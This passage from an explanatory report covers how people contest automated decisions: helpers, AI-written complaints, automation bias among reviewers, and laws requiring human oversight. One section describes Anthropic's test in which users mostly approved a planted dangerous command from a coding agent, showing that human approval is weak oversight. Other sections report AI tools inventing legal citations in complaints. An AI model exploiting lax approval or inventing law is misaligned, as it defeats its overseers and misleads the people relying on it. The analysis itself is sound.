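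The Lords were following the European Court of Human Rights, which gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. That person could offer an alibi without learning who had informed on him, but he could not answer a general allegation that he was "involved in terrorism".

The judgment also quotes another judge, Ouseley, who said that special advocates without instructions can usually test whether evidence is reliable, point out contradictions and suggest innocent explanations. But they can't supply an explanation that only the person knows.

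Lord Hoffmann had argued in an earlier case that a special advocate was always enough, because otherwise the government might have to choose between revealing something dangerous and giving up an order that protected the public. This was a serious argument about secret evidence, but it does not apply when a record is merely long, because nobody is endangered if Ruth sees her own file.

### From secret records to long ones

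The gist rule applies well here. Ruth could only deny a general assertion like "Your needs have changed", but she could answer a specific one like "On 14 April at 3 pm you could get out of bed alone" by saying that her medicine was working at the time. An adviser who read the whole file could see without her help that the nurse's answer contradicted the care log. But if there were no log, only Ruth could explain what was wrong with that answer.

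The ban on contact should not carry over. Ruth's adviser can read page 14, telephone her, and then read the log with her answer in mind. A special advocate would need permission for that call.

An organisation might also tell the affected person less because a helper has seen everything. JUSTICE (2015), a law reform charity, quotes Lord Woolf, who said in a case about a prisoner's parole that appointing a special advocate should not be "a justification for reducing the rights" that someone would otherwise have. Ruth should still get her decision page and data sheet, even if a lawyer has the other 400 pages.

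Special advocates also show how much helpers depend on the institution that supports them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that in April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those then practising, said they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system. In January 2026, government staff entered one special advocate's office and took papers from her safe, some of them legally privileged. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* reports that the judge found no improper purpose but criticised the officials' conduct in five respects. If the council pays for Ruth's adviser, it should have no access to the adviser's notes and no say in whether the adviser keeps the job.

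### How well do AI assistants do?

An AI assistant could read Ruth's file for her, write her objection, or both. She most needs help with reading, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about writing.

In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three language models used 45 physician-checked scenarios to write letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The models scored above 97% on average, and the graders found no invented clinical facts. But the letters needed six kinds of administrative content from other sources. They were also first requests, not appeals, so the models did not have to identify an insurer's mistake. The scores don't show whether an insurer would accept the letters.

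Evidence from real disputes is less encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied US federal civil cases that people brought without a lawyer. It flagged complaints with three features common in AI text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also had these features. After the study adjusted for this, 13.9% of the recent complaints written without a court form looked AI-written.

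The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others, but that count doesn't show whether the citations were real. Among the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Few cases of either kind reached a judgment, and the plaintiff won 3 of 47 flagged cases and 28 of 333 others, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

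AI may have made some of these complaints worse, or it may have helped people file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped. The study can't separate the two. If the second explanation is right, AI probably also helped people file some good cases that would otherwise never have reached a court, so more people could win even if the success rate stayed the same.

Ombudsmen mainly complain about length and invented law. In a sample from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, up to a third of complaints appeared to be largely AI-written, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Some people answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. The head of South Africa's financial ombudsman knows of no case in which AI improved the complainant's chances, according to iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated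 Complaints Filled With False Citations*. But she would have trouble noticing such a case, because a short, accurate complaint written with AI looks like any other good complaint. Officials therefore mostly recognise AI use in bad complaints. Neither article gives a rate for invented citations.

Companies that sell AI appeals report much better results. IntuitionLabs, itself a vendor, cites claims of over 80% success from one company and 70% to 75% from another, and advises readers to treat them as marketing. These figures mean little without the success rate for appeals in general. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024, regardless of who wrote the appeal. Insurers on the US government's insurance marketplace reversed about 34%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). A company could therefore advertise an 80%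 success rate without improving anyone's chances, if most of its customers had Medicare Advantage. A fair test would randomly give some people the tool and others ordinary help with the same kind of denial.

The strongest example of AI as a reader is a US family that used the chatbot Claude to check a $195,000 hospital bill. Business Today's *Claude AI helps US family slash $195,000 hospital bill to $33,000* reports that the hospital at first sent only broad categories of charges. The family asked for an itemised bill, and Claude found possible duplicates in it. After several rounds of discussion, the hospital reduced the bill. One case isn't enough to tell how often this works, but the chatbot could do little until the family had the detailed record.

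### Are more people contesting decisions?

Many complaint bodies and courts have seen sharp increases:

| Body | Cases | Change |
|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026-27 | 228,600 expected | 15% above budget |
| Legal Ombudsman, 2025-26 | 14,259 | Up 37% in a year |
| European Ombudsman, 2025 | Nearly 3,500 | Up 54% in a year |
| UK employment tribunals, April to June 2026 | 14,000 single claims | Up 28% in a year |
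| US federal cases without a lawyer, per quarter | 6,423 since ChatGPT's release | Up 55% on the earlier average |

The first four rows come from LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*, the Legal Ombudsman, The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* and Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). The last row comes from Cohen-Sasson. AI is probably only part of the reason complaints are rising. The Financial Ombudsman Service also blames the cost of living, and many of these disputes are not about automated decisions.

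Appeals against health insurers were still rare in 2024. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 3 in 1,000. Some patients who lost could then go to an independent reviewer, but KFF counted only 5,881 such cases. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a right to outside review. A chatbot that only told people about that right could be useful.

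A more recent survey, reported in *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026), found that about half of the privately insured people who remembered a denial in their family had appealed. This seems to contradict the figures above, but the insurers' data count every denied claim, including duplicates and paperwork errors that a patient may never notice. The people surveyed probably remembered the denials that had consequences for them.

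### One reading for thousands of people

The more people a fault affects, the less time it takes per person to read the record. Ruth's file contains 38 pages of scoring manual and 74 pages about the software, which are the same for everyone the council assesses. Reading these pages takes less than four hours, or about seven seconds per person if they contain a fault that affects 2,000 people.

An association can also find faults that no single file would reveal. Suppose a nurse visited 60 of an association's members with Parkinson's disease, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. Of the 30 she saw in the morning, 3 lost care hours, compared with 15 of the 30 she saw in the afternoon. This suggests that the council's appointment times affect how much care people get. Ruth's file alone would not reveal this, because it shows only a 3 pm visit and a lower score. People who have lost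 hours may be more likely to join the association, but that alone would not explain the gap between morning and afternoon.

The Houston teachers and the sub-postmasters brought collective challenges in court. An ombudsman can sometimes investigate a fault common to many cases without waiting for a complaint. The Welsh ombudsman has had this power since 2019 and has used it to examine homelessness services and carers' needs, according to Haines. The office received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year and now has to queue new cases. If individual complaints take up more of its staff's time, it will have less time for the inquiries that could prevent many of them.

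A collective challenge won't reveal Tomas's mistyped income, because nobody else has that mistake. It can also end in a settlement that suits most members but leaves Ruth with less than she would have won alone. As with the individual appeals against Robodebt, a win does not automatically help people outside the case. The challengers should therefore ask for every affected case to be corrected, including those of people who never complained.

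### Do helpers reach the people who need them?

People with savings, education or a persistent relative are more likely to find a helper, and AI may widen the gap. US courts let people who can't afford the filing fee apply for a waiver. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release.

If those shares are applied to the quarterly averages, cases with a waiver rose by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. So poorer people also filed more cases, but filings by better-off people grew much faster. The study can't show that AI caused either change. Some evidence points the other way, since 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. The Financial Ombudsman Service also thinks AI can help some vulnerable and neurodivergent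 people explain their complaints.

More tools won't be enough for people who never ask for help. If Ruth has agreed in advance, the council could send her decision page to an independent advice service when it writes to her, and an adviser would then call her. Own-initiative investigations and automatic corrections can also help people whom no adviser reaches.

### Whose case is it?

A helper can also take over. Ruth's daughter may think her mother should move into a care home, and a lawyer may want a ruling that helps other clients. AI assistants tend to turn a grievance into a legal claim. According to Media Drum World's summary of a Guardian report, council lawyers said that complaints about things like missed bin collections now cite statutes and case law, sometimes from another country. Many AI-written letters to employers don't mention what the person wants. *AI-Generated Complaints*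 (2026), advice to universities from the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, warns that complainants may not fully understand the polished text they send.

This is a good reason to control what helpers do, but not to reject their work. The National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* says organisations should treat an AI-written complaint like any other. Ruth's 58 mornings are in the log regardless of who writes about them.

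Ruth should give her helper written permission that states which parts of the file they may see, what they may do for her and when it ends. The council should also keep writing to Ruth. If she became unable to decide for herself, a signed form would not be enough, and her daughter would need legal authority to act for her.

Limiting access protects Ruth's privacy, but it can hide evidence. An adviser who didn't see her medical records would miss the neurologist's letter on page 131. If the index describes each document, Ruth can release that letter and keep the rest private. She should be especially careful with AI tools because, as Shakespeare Martineau notes, some public ones have unclear rules on how long they keep personal data. An adviser who wants to use her file in someone else's case should ask her again.

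Ruth's objection should begin with her own words, even if a helper writes the rest: "I can't get out of bed alone in the morning. I want to keep my 24 hours." She should be able to read or hear the whole text and remove anything she disagrees with before it is sent. Checking it also matters because some organisations, including Manchester City Council under its complaints policy, hold people responsible for whatever their AI assistant wrote. If there isn't time for her to check everything before the deadline, the helper should send only her own two sentences and add the arguments once she has approved them.

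## How can official reviewers avoid approving what they have not read?

Ruth's objection eventually reaches an official reviewer. Her 400-page file takes over 13 hours to read at two minutes a page, but a reviewer with 30 cases in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each. That is enough for 8 pages, or 2% of the file. Reading 30 files of this length would take ten working weeks.

Eight pages of Ruth's file could be enough if they were the right ones. The nurse's answer, the scoring rule and last year's answer take up three, which leaves five for the care log. But the reviewer can't find these pages in 16 minutes without help, which normally comes from the office or the software whose decision is under review. If neither points to a problem, the easiest thing to do is approve the decision.

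### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures don't measure how often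 radiologists are misled in a clinic.

Newer experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to match the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in 38. The paper reports a bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate was higher among the cases where it could have misled them.

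*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Telling reviewers to distrust the software could therefore make them reverse good decisions as well as bad ones.

The results may differ partly because of who took part. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own jobs, and strongest among people such as paid online workers, who had little reason to check anything. The radiologists are an exception. But in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists usually noticed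 when a language model had invented something, and they made fewer errors with it than without it.

Most official reviewers know their field and take the work seriously, so they are more like the cardiologists than the online workers. But a reviewer who has read 8 pages has little to check the software's answer against. According to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

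### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which the US health insurer Cigna uses for inexpensive tests and treatments. Software checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis on a claim as a reason for the procedure. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

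One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test showed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor cited his records but still upheld the refusal, because they showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

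Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and said PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer statement, Cigna said the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, matches codes without algorithms or AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna added that the check doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it comes after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

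The 94% fits ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months. But the percentage doesn't show what the doctors did with the claims they denied. It also matters little whether code matching counts as an algorithm. A simple rule may be right about most vitamin D tests, but van Terheyden's letter had a medical director's signature, so he could reasonably have thought a doctor had considered his case.

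Proper review would have been expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial individually can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the test itself, so Cigna used to pay many of these claims without reviewing them. Alan Muney, who developed PxDx, said reviewing every denial would require many more medical directors.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected their claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. But the judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long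 as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with that promise.

On this point the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna had found no PxDx letters for them, and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

Two named plaintiffs remain in the suit over Cigna's automatic denials after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. Cigna has already handed over nearly 2.1 million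 pages, which would take about 70,000 hours to read at two minutes each. The two sides have agreed to use software to help sort them.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, and some agents ask a person for permission along the way. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve commands before it runs them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer might also approve 97%, and the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

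Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The participants also had none of their own work at risk. A referee who has heard a benefit appeal should do better, but a low detection rate would still be serious. Under Nevada's contract for drafting appeal rulings, up to 100 drafts in 1,000 could be wrong. If referees noticed errors only as often as Anthropic's participants did, they would stop 14 of those 100 drafts and sign the other 86.

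Claude Code also shows users plans for larger pieces of work, and they reject 39% of those. This suggests that people think harder about a few substantial questions than about a long series of small ones. Some users probably just want a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they find.

### Laws that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work.

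The cardiology trial suggests that Green's first claim is too broad, because some people can oversee software well when they have the expertise and the evidence. His later comments are closer to this view. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. His proposal doesn't depend on the broader claim. Before relying on a particular group of reviewers, an agency can test whether they can find errors.

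Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

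Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so a reviewer with 16 minutes might have every listed power but no realistic chance to use it. Someone could argue that oversight is not effective, or that support is not adequate, unless the reviewer has enough time to read the evidence. No court has had to decide this because the duty does not apply yet.

The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the duties affected. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The date for AI in products that already have their own safety rules is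 2 August 2028. Some older systems have a further grace period.

### Six remedies

An organisation that wants its reviewers to find mistakes can change how they work, how much they have to do, or what answers they can give. Each change can become a formality.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Time to form a view from the evidence | Reviewers guess, then adopt the software's answer |
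| Written reasons tied to passages | A few minutes per case | Software writes the reasons as well |
| Known wrong cases mixed in | Preparing the cases, plus about 3% of reviewing time if one case in 30 is planted | The planted errors are easy to recognise |
| A caseload limit | More reviewers | Reviewers get more time but no reason to look further |
| Deep review of a random sample | Over 13 hours for a file like Ruth's | Nobody acts on the faults it finds |
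| "Not enough information" as an answer | More enquiries and some delay | The answer counts against the reviewer's targets |

To judge first, Ruth's reviewer would read the care log and the scoring rule and answer the three decisive questions before seeing the nurse's answers. One reason to try this is that wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found when working without help, according to research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

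The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own judgements before seeing the software's answers, but still gave up 38 right answers. Since all of them worked in this order, the experiment can't show whether it helped. The organisation should keep the first judgement on file so that a second person can check every case in which the reviewer switched to the software's answer. In that experiment, the second person would have checked 12% of the assessments, and more than half of the switches were mistakes.

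Requiring written reasons only from reviewers who disagree with a decision can discourage them from correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers should therefore have to write as much to approve a decision as to reverse it.

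The council could ask the reviewer to cite the passage that best supports the cut and the one that counts most strongly against it. In Ruth's case, the reviewer would have to look beyond the nurse's assessment to find the second passage, and would probably reach the log. As with passage-linked summaries, someone still has to check that each passage supports the claim. None of this helps if the reviewer only signs reasons the software drafted.

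Planted cases are a good way to measure attention. Anthropic's 97% approval rate could have come from careful or careless users, and the dangerous command helped to tell them apart. The test didn't show whether planting cases makes people more careful. If the council added one wrong case to each day's 30, a reviewer would see only about 20 planted cases a month, too few to measure one person's detection rate reliably. The council should therefore combine all its reviewers' results, and look at the workload before blaming anyone.

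The planted cases should include missing documents as well as wrong figures, and the council could base them on mistakes it has made before. It must also make sure no planted case leads to a letter or a cut for a real person.

A caseload limit usually costs the most. Suppose a reviewer with a good index can properly decide a case like Ruth's in one hour. The reviewer can then do 8 cases a day instead of 30, so the council needs almost four times as many reviewers. It may not find enough experienced people, whatever it pays. HMRC, for instance, postponed its payroll check in the Child Benefit cases after it had to rely on temporary staff.

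The evidence that more time helps reviewers is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, although those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the experts' errors larger but did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often. A reviewer who has an hour but no particular reason to doubt the software might still approve its decision.

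Reading 2% of the files in full takes as long as reading 2% of every file. In the week it takes one reviewer to handle 150 cases, at 30 a day, a colleague could read three complete files. The council would double the time it spends reading, but it would learn how often the usual eight pages are misleading. Like the audit of unanswered cases, this doesn't directly help people outside the sample, but it can help them indirectly if the council uses the results to choose the eight pages. For example, if care logs often contradict the nurses' answers, every reviewer should see the log.

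A reviewer who hasn't seen enough has to approve or reverse the decision anyway, unless they can answer "not enough information". Approving is usually less work. The Australian officials who could record only whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse were similarly restricted. None of the experiments above tested a "not enough information" option, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

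On a scorecard like Cigna's, using the option would have to count as completing a case, or reviewers would avoid it. The affected person should also keep any existing payment or service while the case is open. If reviewers with 16 minutes per file never use the option in thousands of cases, they are probably approving files they have not read.

Requiring a signature or a ticked box next to "I have read the file" is easy, but neither shows that the reviewer read the file. Explanations from the software aren't a reliable remedy either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

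If an organisation can't afford to have anyone read the evidence, it should leave out the signature and say that software made the decision. A signature with no review behind it could even deprive the affected person of the GDPR's right to contest the decision, which may not apply once an employee is involved. A letter saying that nobody had compared the nurse's answers with her care log would also be useful to Ruth, because she would know that her objection might be the first reason for anyone to compare them.

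## What keeps a right to contest usable?

If a letter told Ruth that nobody had compared the nurse's answers with the care log, she would know what to ask for. The law that covers her case determines whether her council has to do what she asks. Several recent laws give people rights over automated decisions, but most apply only to some decisions, and a short deadline or a deleted file can still make a right unusable.

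### Who has a legal right?

The table compares six sets of rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Human review | Time limit for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Made solely by automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects | The logic involved, under other articles | On request | One month, or up to three for complex requests |
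| UK data protection law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | On request | Usually as above |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None stated |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions that work platforms make or support with automated systems | An explanation, with written reasons for the most serious decisions | Required before an account is closed, and on request afterwards | Two weeks to answer |
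| California privacy rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | Logic, inputs and outputs | An appeal to a person can replace the right to opt out | 45 days for information, which can be extended |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees, if mainly based on software | A description of the employee's own data | Required before the decision | None stated |

The best-known right to contest, in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, lets a person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. But it applies only when the organisation relies on a contract or on the person's explicit consent. If a national law authorises the automated decision, as may happen with benefits, that law has to supply its own safeguards. The Court of Justice widened the article's reach in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision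 if the lender draws strongly on it. Tomas might therefore be covered even if an employee at the bank signed his refusal.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. It kept the rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If Ruth lives in the UK, she has these rights only when Daniel Hale, who approved her cut, had no meaningful involvement in the decision. She can't easily find out, because the council knows how long he spent on her file and she doesn't. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) identified this uncertainty about which decisions the law covers, and noted that people may also lack the information they need to use the right.

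Article 86 of the AI Act does not have this gap, because it applies even if a person makes the final decision. But it gives a right to an explanation, not to a new decision. Its starting date is also open to argument. The 2026 Omnibus postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and that chapter also contains the rules for classifying them. Someone refused a job in December 2026 may therefore not be able to rely on it.

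The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is much closer to a working appeal. It covers delivery riders, drivers and others who get work through an online platform, whether or not they are employees. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

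One of California's two sets of rules, its privacy regulations, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. According to the law firm Manatt's summary, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, this part doesn't apply if a human reviewer can interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, people can opt out, but according to another firm, Lowenstein, a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer.

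SB 947, the September 2026 law on firing by AI, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the person can't corroborate the result, the employer may not use it. The employee gets a separate notice in plain language and can ask for a description of their own data.

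The law gives the employee no right to appeal to the employer and sets no deadline for the employer to answer. The notice has to state that a person corroborated the output, but not what evidence they used. An employee who thinks the evidence was wrong can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can order the employer to maintain the status quo during an investigation. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with what most people lose when they are dismissed.

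Another problem is that the law doesn't define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. In a legal case, once someone shows that the employer used such software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps employees who know about the software. But an employer that decides its reliance was only secondary doesn't have to send the notice, so the employee may never learn that there was anything to complain about. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an earlier bill, vetoed in 2025, would usually have required notice before use and would have covered independent contractors as well as employees.

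None of the six automatically keeps a payment, job or service going while someone contests its loss. Organisations, or the laws on particular benefits, have to provide that.

### Getting an objection in

An appeal deadline should run from effective notice, the day the person could reasonably have known about the decision and how to object. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of notice in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* in 1950. A trust company had announced a court case in a newspaper, although it had the addresses of many of the people whose money was at stake. The court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to reach the people concerned. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) quotes the case in its recommendations on government AI, which followed a workshop of officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates.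 It adds that a notice must explain what a person needs to present to contest the decision.

This makes the deadline less certain for the council, which can't know when each letter is read. It could presume after a few days that a letter has arrived, but accept a simple statement that it hasn't. If Ruth was in hospital until 8 June, she should have the full period from the day she came home, without having to produce hospital records first.

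To make a first objection, a person should only need to say that they disagree and give enough detail to identify the case. They can give reasons after seeing the data sheet. The organisation should not insist on a particular form or word. Mrs Stubbs, the sub-postmaster who kept telephoning about a shortfall, was plainly disputing it before anyone at the helpline used the word "dispute".

The best evidence against such a low threshold comes from a randomised trial on Reddit, *AppealMod* (2024). Users banned from a large forum had to answer extra questions before a volunteer moderator looked at their appeal. Moderators saw only 30% of the appeals but granted about as many as in the control group, so the questions seem to have discouraged mainly people who would have lost anyway.

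A forum ban is a poor model for Ruth's case, though. A sincere forum user can answer the extra questions in a few minutes, whereas illness, fear or a missing document can stop someone with a good case from appealing against a benefit cut. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services in the US and India, found that people needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but that an explanation was not enough. Some feared the consequences of objecting, and others had no access to legal knowledge. A fair compromise is to accept the bare objection, so that the person meets the deadline, and then ask the extra questions by telephone or with help from an adviser.

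Once someone objects, the organisation should normally suspend the harm, for the reasons given under default outcomes. Repayment rules can deter people from using this protection. In many US programmes, a person can keep receiving a benefit during an appeal but may have to repay it if they lose. Someone with a 70% chance of winning and no savings might sensibly give up the payments, or the whole appeal, to avoid the debt. An organisation could reclaim payments only in cases of dishonesty, or at least tell people in advance the most they could owe.

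### A reviewer who can say no

In 2017 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that one of its performance measures was to uphold 80% of the benefit decisions it reconsidered. Staff could still reverse any single decision, but a team that found and corrected mistakes in 40% of its cases would have missed the target. The department later dropped the measure.

A reviewer needs to be free to depart from the software's output without penalty. California's test of human involvement is a reasonable minimum, though it should also require that the reviewer took no part in the original decision.

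*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people usually want a human to review an algorithm's decision because they want control over the process to improve their chances, and think a person is easier to influence than software. In its online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

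This preference isn't evidence that human reviewers are more accurate, since someone with a weak case also benefits from a reviewer who can be persuaded. But influence can be legitimate, as when Ruth explains that her medicine was working at 3 pm. A reviewer that only recalculated her score would ignore that explanation. *Contestability on the Margins* also questions the assumption that human review is enough to make a process accountable, so the organisation should not treat a human reviewer as a substitute for the other parts of an appeal.

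Published standards help reviewers tell a real explanation from a merely charming one, and missing standards are one of the failures on Stewart's list. Ruth's council could publish a rule that a care log covering 60 mornings outweighs an answer from one visit unless there is evidence of a recent change. Ruth would then know what to send, and two reviewers would be more likely to reach the same result. The standards should also state who has to prove what. If the file has no log, Ruth could lose her help if she has to prove that she needs it, but keep it if the council has to prove that she no longer does.

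### Correcting the source and keeping the record

A successful appeal has to correct the source of the error as well as the decision. Suppose the wrong income on Tomas's application came from a credit agency. The bank approves his loan after he complains, but the agency still lists his income as €2,400, and another lender later refuses him. Under the GDPR, he can ask the agency to correct its data, and the agency must then normally inform those it has sent the data to. The bank has no duty to report the error to the agency. A good remedy would include such a report, with a copy to Tomas so that he can check the agency received it.

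The reviewer also needs the record as it was on the day of the decision. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce a decision, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges it later. That requires version control and careful records, including the parameters the model learned from its training data.

Suppose Tomas's bank refuses him a loan in February and retrains its model in March. With his correct income of €3,400, the old model scores him at 0.84 and the new one at 0.78. The threshold is 0.80. If the bank kept only the new model, it would tell him that the mistake made no difference. The old model shows that the bank should have lent to him in February. The new model may be relevant to a fresh application, but the bank needs the old one to check whether the first refusal was wrong.

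Tomas's record should therefore include:

- the data used, with their sources and dates
- the model version, its settings and the threshold
- the output, and anything a person changed afterwards
- the notice he received and evidence of how it was delivered
- the rules and guidance in force on that day

Reproducing a decision is harder with software that generates text. A language model can produce a different ruling from the same documents because some of its word choices are partly random, and a supplier may withdraw the version an agency used. Nevada's unemployment agency would need to keep each draft ruling, the instructions and documents given to the tool, and the referee's edits. A reviewer could then see which document the draft had missed, even if nobody could generate that draft again.

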